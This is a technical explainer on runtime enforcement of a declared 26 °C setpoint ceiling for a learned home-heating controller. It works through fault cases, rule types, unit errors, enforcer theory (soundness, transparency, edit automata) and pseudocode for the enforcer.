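# Enforcing a declared safety limit on a learned heating controller at runtime

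## The thermostat example and the ideas it needs

Runtime enforcement keeps a program within a declared limit while it runs. A second, much smaller program checks each command before it reaches the equipment and changes any that would break the limit. The method suits learned controllers, which are programs, such as neural networks, trained on data to turn sensor readings into commands for equipment. Nobody writes their behaviour line by line, so an engineer who reads their code learns little about what they will command.

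Consider a house with a learned controller for its heating. The developer has declared that the controller must never command more than 26 °C. The room is at 21 °C when a faulty reading of 6 °C reaches the controller, and the controller commands 31 °C. Nothing inside it has broken. Its training makes it compute 31 °C for a very cold room, and the room is not cold. A reading like this one, which fails to describe the world because of a fault, a software error or an attack, is a corrupted input. O'Neill and Zhu (2021), in *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, describe sensor faults as frequent in smart buildings and attacks as possible, and they warn that bad readings can push a building outside its required temperatures. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.)

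### Two levels of control

Every five minutes, the learned controller sends the thermostat a setpoint, which is a target temperature. Only the thermostat switches the heater on and off, using its own sensor to reach that target. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) gives the switching rule. The thermostat turns the heater on when the room has fallen a fixed margin below the setpoint and off when the room reaches the setpoint. In between, the heater stays as it was. A smaller margin keeps the room temperature steadier but makes the heater switch more often and wear out sooner. The arithmetic below ignores the margin.

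Under this rule, the setpoint determines when the heater stops but doesn't change its heat output while it runs. An on/off heater warms a room at the same rate whether the setpoint is 24 °C or 31 °C.

This arrangement has been used in practice. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a learned controller for a month in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. The controller first learned to imitate the existing heating control from about a month of records. Then, once an hour, it chose a setpoint and sent it over the internet to a heat pump's thermostat. A fixed rule outside the learned program barred every setpoint below 17 °C. The thermostat example has an upper limit instead of a lower one, but the mechanism is the same.

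In that trial, the controller took its temperature from a sensor in the return-air duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere in the house. Their temperature readings can therefore differ even when both sensors work, and the thermostat often stopped the heating earlier than the controller's plan assumed. Failures of the external interface or the measurement system also interrupted the learned controller five times, for a total of about seven days.

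Industrial cooling has used a similar division for longer. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe neural networks that choose cooling actions for Google's data centres every five minutes. Software checks each action against limits set by the human operators, and the local control system then checks it against its own limits. This is the company's own account, and it reports energy savings but not how often the checks intervened.

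### The example house

The house is an invention. Its numbers are round so that a reader can redo every calculation:

- The room starts at 21 °C, and the outdoor temperature stays at 0 °C.
- The heater gives 8 kW when it is on and nothing when it is off.
- The house loses 0.2 kW for every degree by which the room is warmer than the outdoors.
- Warming the room by one degree takes 2 kWh, which is the house's heat capacity.

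Heat that enters and does not leak out warms the room. With the heater on, T the room temperature in °C and t the time in hours, that gives

2 · dT/dt = 8 − 0.2 · (T − 0)

At 21 °C the house loses 4.2 kW. The remaining 3.8 kW warms the room by 1.9 °C per hour at first. The loss grows as the room warms, and at 40 °C it equals the heater's full 8 kW, so a heater that never stops drives the room towards 40 °C. The solution of the equation is

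T(t) = 40 − 19 · exp(−t/10)

where 19 is the gap between the starting temperature and 40 °C. The 10 is the time constant in hours, heat capacity divided by heat loss (2 / 0.2). After one time constant the room has covered 63.2% of the gap and stands at about 33 °C. It passes 26 °C after about 3 hours and 31 °C after about 7.5 hours.

A room at 21 °C can warm by at most 0.16 °C in the five minutes between two setpoints. A bad reading therefore does almost no harm in this house if it is gone by the next step, but it does considerable harm if it lasts all evening.

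The equation is the simplest one in common use for a heated room. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give the same form with extra terms for sunlight and for heat from people and appliances, and Mulayim and colleagues also included heat that flows in and out of the building's own mass. For the Indiana house, one of their fitting methods found a heat capacity of 6.5 kWh per °C and a loss to the outdoors of about 0.49 kW per °C; the other, on data from a different winter, found 4.8 and about 0.93. The invented house has a lower heat capacity and is better insulated than the Indiana house. Its constants are exact by definition, but those of a real house are uncertain, here by nearly a factor of two in the heat loss.

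### What an invariant is

An invariant is a condition that must hold at every moment the system runs. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (Katoen, 2007), a lecture on the automatic checking of designs, defines it formally. A run of the system is a sequence of states A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, and Φ is a condition that is true or false of a single state. The invariant holds for the run if Φ is true of every Aⱼ. In the thermostat example, Φ is "the commanded setpoint is at most 26 °C", and 26 °C is the setpoint ceiling. A maximum for the room's actual temperature would be a different condition, a temperature ceiling, and whether it held would depend on physics as well as on commands.

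Because Φ concerns one state at a time, a program can check an invariant without storing earlier states. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. "Never green for both roads" is an invariant, but "never change from green for one road to green for the other without red for both in between" is not, because checking it requires the previous lights as well as the current ones.

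### Proving beforehand and checking while running

Lecture slides from the University of Iowa list the main ways an engineer can try to establish an invariant before the system goes into service. Simulation is easy but guarantees nothing about the cases left out. A mathematical proof covers every case but usually takes manual work. Model checking automatically explores every state the system can reach, but it works less well as designs grow.

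*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) verifies a heating and cooling controller before it runs. It extracts a decision tree, a chain of simple yes/no tests, to serve as the controller, and then verifies the tree's setpoints for an infinite set of inputs. One criterion is that the setpoint must be above the room temperature when the room is too cold. A controller that responds to a reading of 6 °C with a setpoint of 31 °C meets that criterion. The proof covers how the setpoint relates to the reading, but not whether the reading is correct. A proof that no input leads to a setpoint above 26 °C would be stronger and would also cover corrupted inputs, but someone would have to repeat it each time the controller learned something new.

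The alternative is to check the system as it runs. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) distinguishes model checking, which examines all possible behaviours of a model, from runtime verification, which examines what the system actually does. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report from a European research network, describes runtime verification as a lightweight complement to model checking that gives precise information about one run but limited coverage of the rest. A runtime check provides no evidence about future commands, but this hardly matters for the setpoint ceiling because those commands will pass through the same check. The check compares two numbers, so it works the same way however complicated the neural network is.

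Some requirements cannot be checked at runtime. For example, a monitor can never establish that "the room will eventually be warm" has been violated, because the room may still warm up later. It can check a ceiling on the commanded temperature, because a single command of 31 °C violates the ceiling and can be detected immediately.

### Monitors and enforcers

A monitor is a program that observes a running system and reports when an invariant is broken. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) defines it as a program that returns yes or no about the current run without influencing that run. A monitor in the example house would record that 31 °C exceeds 26 °C, but the thermostat would still receive 31 °C.

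An enforcer sits between the controller and the equipment and changes or blocks commands that would break an invariant. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) distinguishes a monitor, which recognises an invalid run, from an enforcer, which also turns it into a valid one. That requirement alone is too easy to meet, because an enforcer could ignore the controller and send 20 °C all winter without ever breaking the ceiling. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) therefore also requires the enforcer to forward unmodified any command that keeps the property satisfied. Bloem and colleagues set both requirements and add that a correction should be as small as possible.

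Their case for enforcers is that a complete traffic-light controller, with its sensors, push buttons and traffic optimisation, may be too complex to prove correct, but a handful of critical rules is not. The enforcer deals only with those rules, so it can stay small, and an engineer can certify it without certifying the rest of the design. They made this argument for digital hardware, whose signals are on or off. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), a survey, extends the idea to learned controllers and describes two new difficulties. Many enforcers must act in real time, and the behaviour of the surroundings may be partly unknown in advance. Neither difficulty matters much for a setpoint ceiling, because comparing two numbers takes far less than five minutes and requires no knowledge of the house. Enforcing a limit on the room's temperature does require such knowledge.

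### Three faults

When the example's controller receives a correct reading of 21 °C, it commands a setpoint of 21 °C. It commands higher setpoints for lower readings, such as 24 °C for a reading of 18 °C and 31 °C for a reading of 6 °C. In each fault below, the false reading persists while the room warms, and there is no safeguard.

| Case | Controller receives | Thermostat reads | Setpoint | What the room does |
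| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound input | 21 °C | true temperature | 21 °C | stays at 21 °C |
| Fault A | 6 °C | true temperature | 31 °C | passes 26 °C after about 3 hours, stops at 31 °C after about 7.5 |
| Fault B | 6 °C | 6 °C | 31 °C | climbs towards 40 °C |
| Fault C | 18 °C | true temperature | 24 °C | stops at 24 °C after about 1.7 hours |

Fault A is the case described at the beginning. The controller uses a false reading, but the thermostat's own sensor works correctly, so the thermostat turns the heater off at whatever setpoint it receives.

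In fault B, the thermostat also reads the bad sensor. It registers 6 °C however warm the room gets, so the heater never turns off. After a day, the room is at about 38 °C.

Fault C doesn't break any rule, because 24 °C is below the ceiling. The room still ends up three degrees warmer than it would with correct input, and holding it there takes an average of 4.8 kW instead of 4.2 kW, about 14% more heat. An enforcer that meets both requirements above must let this command through.

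Fault A leaves more choice of response. Clipping would replace 31 °C with the limit, 26 °C, which satisfies the ceiling but is still five degrees more than the house needs. A fallback, meaning whatever the system does when it treats the controller's command as unreliable, might come closer to 21 °C, but the system needs some basis for treating the command that way. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) raises this difficulty for learned control of radio networks, where a safeguard that switches to a simpler controller under a certain condition may be unable to evaluate that condition when the measurement is corrupt. The setpoint ceiling avoids this problem because checking it requires only the command. Detecting that the room is not at 6 °C, or not at 18 °C, requires another source of information. The design therefore has to specify what to send to the thermostat when the reading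 is false and how the system would detect that.

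## Writing the ceiling as a rule a program can check

A program can't test "never too hot" because the phrase doesn't specify a quantity or a number. Brown University's lecture slides *Verification and invariants* suggest describing the bad event precisely enough for a computer to recognise it. The invariant is then that this event never happens. In the example house, the bad event is a setpoint above 26 °C being sent to the thermostat. To write this down, the developer has to settle several points that the everyday phrase leaves open.

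### The declaration in full

| Point to settle | Declaration for the example house |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity | The setpoint that the learned controller sends to the thermostat, not the temperature of the room |
| Unit | Degrees Celsius, named in the message that carries the setpoint |
| Bound | At most 26.0; a command of exactly 26.0 passes |
| When | At every command, before it reaches the thermostat, so once every five minutes |
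| Command above the bound | The thermostat receives 26.0 °C instead, and the enforcer records the time, the command and the reading behind it |
| Missing or unreadable command | The thermostat receives nothing and keeps its last setpoint, and the enforcer records the gap |
| Who may change the bound | The occupants may lower it; only the developer may raise it, with a dated reason; the learned controller may do neither |

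Sending 26 °C is only the simplest response to a violation, and another may suit the house better.

A developer can easily promise a limit on one quantity and check another. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues find that studies report comfort tolerances in different forms, and ask that a limit, and the measure of how far a system breaks it, be stated in the same terms as the guarantee. A developer who promises that "the room stays below 26 °C" but checks setpoints doesn't meet this requirement, because sunlight alone can heat the room past 26 °C.

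The entry for missing commands follows a practice called failing closed, in which the checker rejects anything it cannot confirm is acceptable. *Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling* (2026) applies this to heat-pump schedules. Its checker rejects a schedule that is missing, malformed or in breach of a limit, and it also rejects the request when the planning program runs out of attempts. Whether a check fails closed can depend on how its comparison is worded. Most programming languages have a special value for a failed calculation, "not a number", and any test of whether it is above or below another value returns "false". The rule "replace the command if it is above 26" therefore lets this value through, while "forward the command only if it is at most 26" stops it.

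The last entry is there because limits change. 8 Sidor's *Regler om värme* (2026) reports that Swedish rules allow at most 26 °C in care homes, and that the government has let the public health agency require a lower limit where necessary. An operator there may have to lower a ceiling at short notice. A request to raise one deserves more suspicion.

Instead of declaring a ceiling, a developer could train the controller with a penalty for high temperatures. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated heat pump. Controllers that treated the comfort range as a hard limit left it less than those trained with a penalty, but they used more energy, even at the heaviest penalty. The difference shrank as the penalty grew. Both approaches shape the controller's decisions, so if its input is false,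 neither replaces a check on the command it finally sends.

### Kinds of rule

A fixed ceiling is the simplest of several rules a developer might declare. In the formulas below, s(k) is the setpoint at step k, s(k−1) is the setpoint sent five minutes earlier, and m(k) is the measured room temperature. The last two columns show when a monitor would first report the fault if the setpoint was 21 °C beforehand and nothing intervened.

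| Rule | Formula | Needed besides the command | Fault A (31 °C) | Fault C (24 °C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed bound | s(k) ≤ 26 | nothing | at once | never |
| Bound on change | −1 ≤ s(k) − s(k−1) ≤ 1 | the last setpoint sent | at once | at once |
| Bound that depends on the situation | if m(k) > 23.5, then s(k) < m(k) | a trusted reading | after 1.4 hours | after 1.4 hours |
| Rule over time | at most 6 of the latest 12 setpoints are above 23 | the 11 setpoints before this one | after 30 minutes | after 30 minutes |

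Only the fixed bound can be decided from the command alone. It is also the only rule here that misses fault C.

The bound on change would work less well in a house than the table suggests. It would miss a sensor that drifts slowly, because the drift never produces a jump, and it would stop an ordinary morning change from 17 °C to 21 °C. The enforcer must also compare each requested setpoint with the last one sent, not the last one the controller asked for. Otherwise it stops the first request for 31 °C, compares the second with the first, finds no change and lets it through. Even a correct version only delays a persistent fault. At one degree per step, the setpoint climbs from 21 °C to 31 °C in 50 minutes, while the room needs about 7.5 hours to follow. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), an account of the Indiana trial, leaves limits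 on the rate of change to future work and proposes them as a training penalty, mainly to protect the equipment.

The bound that depends on the situation can stop the heater from running in a room that is already warm, which the fixed ceiling cannot do. During a spell of hot weather, HCPA, an association of care providers, told care homes to check that automatic timers had not switched the heating on. If the sun has already warmed a room to 25 °C, a setpoint of 26 °C satisfies the ceiling but still runs the heater. The conditional rule forbids that setpoint, but it needs a correct temperature reading. In fault A, a check that used the controller's false reading of 6 °C would permit any setpoint. The times in the table assume that the check uses the thermostat's own sensor, which works in faults A and C. In fault B that sensor is faulty, so the rule needs a third source for the temperature.

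Baird and Coogan's *Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications* gives an example of a rule over time, in which a temperature may exceed a threshold for no more than 2 seconds in any 4-second window. They point out that this is not a condition on a single state. They write such rules in signal temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually" that apply over a stated period. In their case study, a signal may leave its permitted band if it returns within two seconds and then stays there for two seconds. A monitor may therefore need four seconds of later signal to judge one moment, because the two periods add up.

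The heating rule in the table depends only on the past, so the enforcer can check whether a setpoint would break it before sending that setpoint. The slides from Brown University show how to turn a rule with memory into an ordinary invariant. A small monitor stores the relevant history as its state, the developer marks some states as errors, and the invariant is that the monitor never enters an error state. Here the stored state is a list of eleven setpoints. The threshold needs to be chosen carefully because correct heating can come close to breaking the rule. On a cold morning with the room truly at 18 °C, the controller rightly commands 24 °C, and the room takes about half an hour to gain its first degree, which is nearly long enough to break the rule.

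### The 2024 criteria and what followed

The conditional rule comes from *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, whose proof for a decision-tree controller rests on three criteria:

- When the room is warmer than the comfort range, the setpoint must be below the room temperature.
- When the room is colder than the comfort range, the setpoint must be above the room temperature.
- When the room is within the range, the estimated probability that it stays there must exceed a threshold that the building manager chooses.

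The winter comfort range was 20 to 23.5 °C. The researchers restricted only the direction of the setpoint, not its distance from the room temperature, because a room half a degree too warm may already be cooling fast. Ordering the lowest setpoint for the next 15 minutes would then leave it too cold.

In tests of the method on a simulated five-zone building in January, the estimated probability of staying comfortable was 94.6% with Pittsburgh's weather and 95.1% with Tucson's. No branch of either tree broke the criterion for warm rooms. In the Tucson tree, 88 of the 1,646 possible decisions broke the criterion for cold rooms, and the verification program reset each of them to the middle of the comfort range. Both criteria then held without exception, but the probability was still an estimate based on sampled weather and a learned model of the building.

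The ceiling came from the controller's list of options, not from any of the three criteria. The controller could choose only whole numbers from 15 to 23 °C for heating, so it could not command 31 °C.

Later systems give the controller more freedom and check its output while they run. In *ThermoLLM* (2026), a large language model writes heating and cooling setpoints for five zones every 15 minutes. A program then checks that each heating setpoint is between 12 and 23.25 °C, that each cooling setpoint is between 23.25 and 30 °C, and that heating is below cooling. With those ranges, the third check excludes only the case where both setpoints are 23.25 °C. It becomes useful if somebody later widens one range without adjusting the other.

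### Trigger, rule and action

A developer with several such rules needs a common form for them. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, propose one for operating systems, where learned programs have begun to take over decisions about memory and storage. Each declaration, which they call a guardrail, has one or more triggers that set when to check, one or more rules that state what must be true, and one or more actions that take effect if a rule is broken. A trigger is either a timer or a call to a particular function in the program. Because triggers and rules are separate, a developer can check a rule more or less often without rewriting it.

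The worked example guards LinnOS, a learned model that predicts whether a storage device will answer a request quickly or slowly. If the model predicts "slow", the system sends the request to another copy of the data. If it wrongly predicts "fast", the request waits on a slow device, an error called a false submit. The trigger is a timer that runs once a second. The rule is that false submits make up at most 5% of predictions. If the rule is broken, the action sets a switch that turns the model off and returns the decision to the operating system's default policy. In a trial run, the average response time fell after the guardrail acted. This is a preliminary demonstration on one model.

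The slides by Saxena and colleagues also show that LinnOS itself must update the share of false submits in a common store and check the switch before using its predictions. The guardrail therefore depends on the program it guards, and a developer of a safety limit would rather avoid that dependence.

For the thermostat, an equivalent of the false submit is a command for more heat in a room that is already too warm. The controller sends 288 commands a day. Suppose that the monitor counts as wrong every setpoint at or above the thermostat's reading while that reading exceeds 23.5 °C:

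```
guardrail heating-a-warm-room {
  trigger: every 5 minutes
  rule:    share of wrong commands in the last 24 hours <= 0.05
  action:  learned controller off, fixed setpoint of 21 °C on
}
```

Fifteen wrong commands exceed 5% of 288. In fault A, the fifteenth comes about 2.6 hours after the fault begins, when the room is at 25.3 °C. The guardrail triggers on a pattern of errors rather than a single one, which is appropriate for monitoring quality. Because no setpoint may exceed the ceiling, the function that sends a setpoint has to trigger the ceiling check, and the rule is s(k) ≤ 26.

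The actions fit the ceiling less well. Saxena and colleagues define four: record the violation, replace the learned program with a known one, retrain the learned program, or lower the priority of some tasks. None of these corrects a single value, such as by replacing 31 °C with 26 °C. That would need a custom action written by the developer, which the grammar in the slides allows but the grammar in the paper does not.

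### Choosing the number

The formula works with 20, 26 or 35 °C as the ceiling, and the choice depends on what the limit is for. Health Canada's *Guidance on upper indoor temperature limits* (2026) recommends that homes stay at or below 26 °C to protect people aged 60 and over. It presents this as a threshold for health rather than comfort, and warns that it may not protect people who are very frail or have several illnesses. It also advises avoiding 26 to 31 °C whenever possible, especially overnight, and describes 31 °C, the temperature at which fault A leaves the room, as the point above which harm to health rises steeply.

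The evidence behind the number is moderate. In one laboratory study, 16 healthy older adults spent eight hours at each of 22, 26, 31 and 36 °C. Body temperature and strain on the heart changed little at 22 and 26 °C and increased at 31 and 36 °C. The study tested no temperatures between 26 and 31 °C, so its results cannot show exactly where harm begins. WHO (2018) sets no single maximum for all regions because people adapt to their climate. Its housing guidelines cite an earlier finding of no demonstrable risk to healthy, sedentary people between 18 and 24 °C, but contain no firm conclusion about health above 24 °C.

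Officials wrote many of these limits for summer. In 2025, Kingston, Ontario, voted for a by-law that sets a limit of 26 °C from 1 June to 30 September, but only in flats that already have air conditioning (Global News, *Ontario needs maximum temperature bylaws as extreme heat settles in*). A heating controller works mostly in the other months, when Swedish guidance is stricter. It gives 26 °C as an air temperature in summer and 24 °C as an operative temperature, which combines the air temperature with the warmth of the surrounding surfaces, for the rest of the year (Fastighetstidningen, *Så klarar du värmeböljan*). A developer who uses any of these figures for a setpoint has to remember that they describe the temperature in the room.

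The ceiling should be no lower than the highest command the controller gives when it is working correctly, which is 24 °C if the room never falls below 18 °C in ordinary use. A ceiling of 23 °C would make the enforcer step in every morning the room is down to 18 °C, and people who see constant interventions tend to switch the safeguard off. A ceiling of 31 °C would not stop fault A. A ceiling of 24 °C would match the Swedish figure but leave no margin for a reading slightly below 18 °C. The example's 26 °C leaves two degrees of margin and agrees with Health Canada, though 25 °C might be better for a house with frail occupants.

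Saxena and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them automatically as the system's behaviour becomes known. This is reasonable for response times, but a loose health limit leaves the occupants unprotected in the first weeks, when nobody yet knows how the controller behaves. It is safer to enforce 26 °C from the first day and only record how often the controller exceeds 25 or 24 °C, so that the developer can judge a tighter limit before imposing it.

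### When rules conflict

A heating system usually needs a floor as well. The British government advises in *Keeping warm and well* that low indoor temperatures can seriously affect health, especially for people who are older or ill. The Physiological Society (2025) cites a recommended minimum of 16 °C for British workplaces, or 13 °C where the work is physically active. A setpoint floor of 18 °C and a ceiling of 26 °C give the controller an eight-degree range.

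The ceiling and the floor can conflict when different people set them. Suppose a landlord lowers the ceiling to 20 °C to save energy, and a carer raises the floor to 21 °C for a frail tenant. Each rule is sensible, but no setpoint satisfies both. If the bounds are fixed, a program can detect the conflict as soon as someone enters the second number, and it should reject the change then, before the enforcer has to apply both rules at night. The people involved should decide which bound gives way, and the declaration should record their decision.

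Other conflicts depend on timing and are harder to see in advance. Suppose the last setpoint was 26 °C when an occupant lowers the ceiling to 24 °C. The bound on change now requires at least 25 °C, and the ceiling requires at most 24 °C. If separate enforcers apply the two rules, one lowers the setpoint to 24 °C and the other raises it to 25 °C. Saxena and colleagues warn of such loops, in which preventing one violation causes another and the system swings between them. Ranking the rules resolves this conflict. The ceiling should take precedence because it protects people, while the bound on change mostly protects equipment.

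### Units

A correct rule with a correct number still fails if two programs interpret the number in different units. The air conditioner in a Brown University exercise reports its desired temperature in hundredths of a degree Fahrenheit, so 26 °C appears as 7880. One heating system can also mix units. A review by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues mostly uses Celsius but gives one building's daytime heating setpoint as 69.8 °F, which is 21 °C.

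Suppose first that the developer enters the ceiling in Fahrenheit, as 78.8, while the controller sends temperatures in Celsius. The enforcer compares 31 with 78.8 and allows it, and would allow 60 as well. Because the enforcer never intervenes, its empty log could be mistaken for evidence that the controller stays below the ceiling.

The opposite error does more immediate harm. The controller and the thermostat both use Fahrenheit, but the enforcer reads the numbers as Celsius. It reads a sound command of 69.8 °F as 69.8 °C and replaces it with 26. The thermostat reads this as 26 °F, or about −3 °C, and keeps the heater off. With 0 °C outdoors, the room falls below 18 °C after about an hour and a half and reaches about 8 °C after ten hours. The enforcer logs an intervention every five minutes.

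Naming the unit in every message prevents both errors if all the programs respect it. A range check adds a second defence, because household setpoints lie between about 5 and 35 °C, or 41 and 95 °F, and the two ranges do not overlap. An enforcer that expects Celsius can therefore reject any number outside 5 to 35 as unreadable instead of clipping it, so a command of 69.8 leaves the last good setpoint in place. The ceiling needs the same check when somebody enters it, because a ceiling of 78.8 does not produce any out-of-range commands that would reveal the mistake.

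## Where the check sits and what it may change

When a monitor reports a setpoint of 31 °C, someone still has to act on the report. In the example house there is time to act, because in fault A the room takes about three hours to pass 26 °C, but everyone may be asleep when the alert arrives. Other devices allow almost no time. *Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* (2019) criticises defences that only raise a warning, because an attack can succeed before anyone intervenes. An enforcer avoids this delay by changing the command itself, so the developer also has to define what it may change.

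### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, call the two requirements for an enforcer soundness and transparency. An enforcer is sound if everything it lets out obeys the declared rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. For the thermostat, let c(k) be the controller's command at step k and s(k) the setpoint that the enforcer sends:

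- Soundness: s(k) ≤ 26 at every step.
- Transparency: if c(k) ≤ 26, then s(k) = c(k).

The enforcer that always sends 20 °C is sound but not transparent, while a plain cable, which passes every command unchanged, meets only the transparency requirement. An enforcer that meets both requirements must pass commands up to 26 °C unchanged, but it can replace a higher command with any value within the limit. It could even replace 31 °C with 5 °C, so choosing the corrected value is a separate decision.

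Whether a change preserves the meaning depends on the application. Ligatti and colleagues distinguish two kinds of enforcement. Under precise enforcement, the enforcer accepts each action of a valid run before it looks at the next. Under effective enforcement, the output only has to be equivalent to the original, so the enforcer may hold actions back and release them later. In their example of a market, it holds back "take apples" until "pay" arrives and then releases both. An enforcer that can do this can enforce any rule about single runs. Holding actions back does not work for heating, though, because a setpoint held back in the morning and released in the afternoon is no longer the same command, so the thermostat needs precise enforcement.

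### Halting, dropping and inserting

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyses mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when its next step would break a policy. It proves that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation shows up after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired by later ones. The setpoint ceiling is a safety property.

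Ligatti and colleagues then treated the enforcer as an editor of the program's actions. They defined four abstract machines with different powers:

| Machine | What it may do | Response to 31 °C when the last setpoint was 21 °C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation automaton | Halt the program | Stops the controller; the thermostat keeps 21 °C |
| Suppression automaton | Halt the program or drop single actions | Drops the command; the thermostat keeps 21 °C and the controller continues |
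| Insertion automaton | Halt the program or add actions | Sends a permitted setpoint, then stops the controller |
| Edit automaton | All of these | Drops the command, sends a permitted setpoint and lets the controller continue |

An enforcer that replaces one command with another is therefore an edit automaton. Ligatti and colleagues prove that, if the program may issue its actions in any order, all four machines can precisely enforce the same rules, namely the safety properties. For the ceiling, being able to do more than stop the program affects only what happens in the house after a violation. With a truncation automaton, a single bad reading at night ends learned control until somebody restarts it, so a house set to 17 °C for the night stays at 17 °C the next day.

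### Why physical equipment is harder

A house keeps losing heat after its controller halts, whereas a halted program on an office computer does no further harm. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but no halting mechanism can enforce it, because time continues to pass after the halt. The heating equivalent would be "the thermostat receives a current setpoint at least every ten minutes". Stopping the controller would break this rule, but an enforcer that can insert commands can satisfy it by sending its own setpoint.

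*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), a paper on the computers that run factory machinery, compares its own enforcer with an earlier one called C². Both can suppress a command, but C² cannot send one itself when the controller fails to produce a correct command in time.

The example thermostat tolerates missing commands because it keeps its last setpoint, but a drone that kept following its last movement command could fly out of its permitted area.

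Some enforcers must also act between the controller's commands. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* simulates a car that starts 95 m behind another and must stay more than 10 m away. Its faulty controller can send a command once a second, and without an enforcer the car gets too close. The enforcer delays one acceleration by 0.29 seconds and drops a later one. It also inserts two commands, at 5.22 and 10.67 seconds, because the distance changes continuously. A setpoint stays constant until somebody sends a new one, so the ceiling check doesn't need to act between commands. But a limit on the room's temperature would need an enforcer that looks ahead, as the car's does.

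### Checking readings as well as commands

An enforcer can edit both the controller's inputs and its outputs. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) presents one for programs that run in repeated steps. At each step, the enforcer edits the input if it breaks the rule, runs the program on the result, and edits the program's output if necessary before sending it on. Pinisetty and colleagues call this order causality and add two more requirements to soundness and transparency. Instantaneity means that the enforcer releases exactly one event for each event it receives, without delay. Monotonicity means that it cannot take back anything it has released.

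The thermostat's declared rule is to send nothing when a command is unreadable, which does not satisfy instantaneity. Resending the last setpoint would satisfy it and have the same effect on a working thermostat.

Their example has two input signals, A and B, and an output signal, R. B must never be on at the same time as A or R. If A and B arrive together, the enforcer randomly passes on A alone, B alone or neither, all of which satisfy the rule. A room temperature reading chosen at random from the permitted values would also satisfy the rule, but it would be useless to the controller.

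If the developer declares that a reading must lie between 10 and 35 °C, an enforcer on the input side would reject the 6 °C reading of faults A and B but pass the 18 °C reading of fault C unchanged. Replacing 6 °C with the nearest permitted value, 10 °C, would not help much. The controller commands more heat for lower readings, so its command for 10 °C lies somewhere between 24 and 31 °C and may still exceed the ceiling. The output check therefore remains necessary, and choosing a better substitute for the reading requires information about the room. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) makes the related general point that inputs and outputs need different treatment, and that a monitor attached only to the system has limited control over its inputs. Such a monitor can withhold a false reading from the controller, but it cannot make a broken sensor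 produce a true one.

Pinisetty and colleagues study only on/off signals. *Shield Synthesis for Real*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, presents a method for real-valued signals, which on/off techniques do not handle. An engineer needs neither method to enforce a single upper limit on a single number and can write the enforcer by hand.

### The thermostat's enforcer

```
every 5 minutes:
    c = newest command received since the last step, or NOTHING
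    s = enforce(c)
    if s is not NOTHING: send s to the thermostat

enforce(c):
    if c is NOTHING, or its reading is over 10 minutes old:
        log "no current command", c;   return NOTHING
    if c.unit is not "C", or c.value does not convert to a number:
        log "unreadable", c;           return NOTHING
    if 5 <= c.value <= 26:
        log "passed", c;               return c.value
    if 26 < c.value <= 35:
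        log "above ceiling", c;        return 26
    log "unreadable", c;               return NOTHING
```

A timer starts the program so that it runs even when no command arrives. The fourth test uses 26 as the corrected value, but the developer can choose another. A command of 4 °C is below the ceiling, but this enforcer drops it because it is probably a unit error. The enforcer is transparent only if the declared rule includes the allowed range, so the full rule is "a current command in Celsius between 5 and 26".

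The argument for soundness is that if the thermostat starts with a setpoint of at most 26 °C, and every setpoint it receives later is at most 26 °C, it never holds a higher one. This assumes that the starting setpoint is acceptable and that only the enforcer sends new ones. Beginners usually get the comparison with 26 °C right but overlook the cases below.

A command that is "not a number" fails both range tests, reaches the last line and never gets to the thermostat. Taking the smaller of the command and 26 instead would be unreliable, because in Python `min(c, 26)` returns "not a number" in this case, while `min(26, c)` returns 26. Checking that the value converts to a number does not help, because Python converts the text "nan" without an error.

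**A missing or late command.** De Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, add a "temporal enforcer", which sends a simple safe command just before the deadline if the main program has not finished. They reserve C + E milliseconds for the task in advance, where C is the most time the main program needs and E is the most the temporal enforcer needs. The operating system interrupts the main program after C milliseconds, which leaves time for the enforcer to run.

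They tested this on a small drone inside a virtual fence, while a person sent it unpredictable commands with a game controller. An enforcer checked each command with a general-purpose logic solver whose maximum running time they could not guarantee. When the solver took too long, the temporal enforcer made the drone hover and kept it inside the fence. The safety check itself was the slow component in this experiment, which is a good reason to keep a check as simple as two comparisons.

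A late command may also be based on an old reading, and de Niza and colleagues leave the handling of such commands to each application. Suppose the controller commands 24 °C for a room at 18 °C, but the message arrives 90 minutes late, after earlier commands have warmed the room to 21 °C. The ceiling allows 24 °C, so only the test of the reading's age stops the command. That test requires synchronized clocks and must use the time the temperature was measured, not the time the message was sent.

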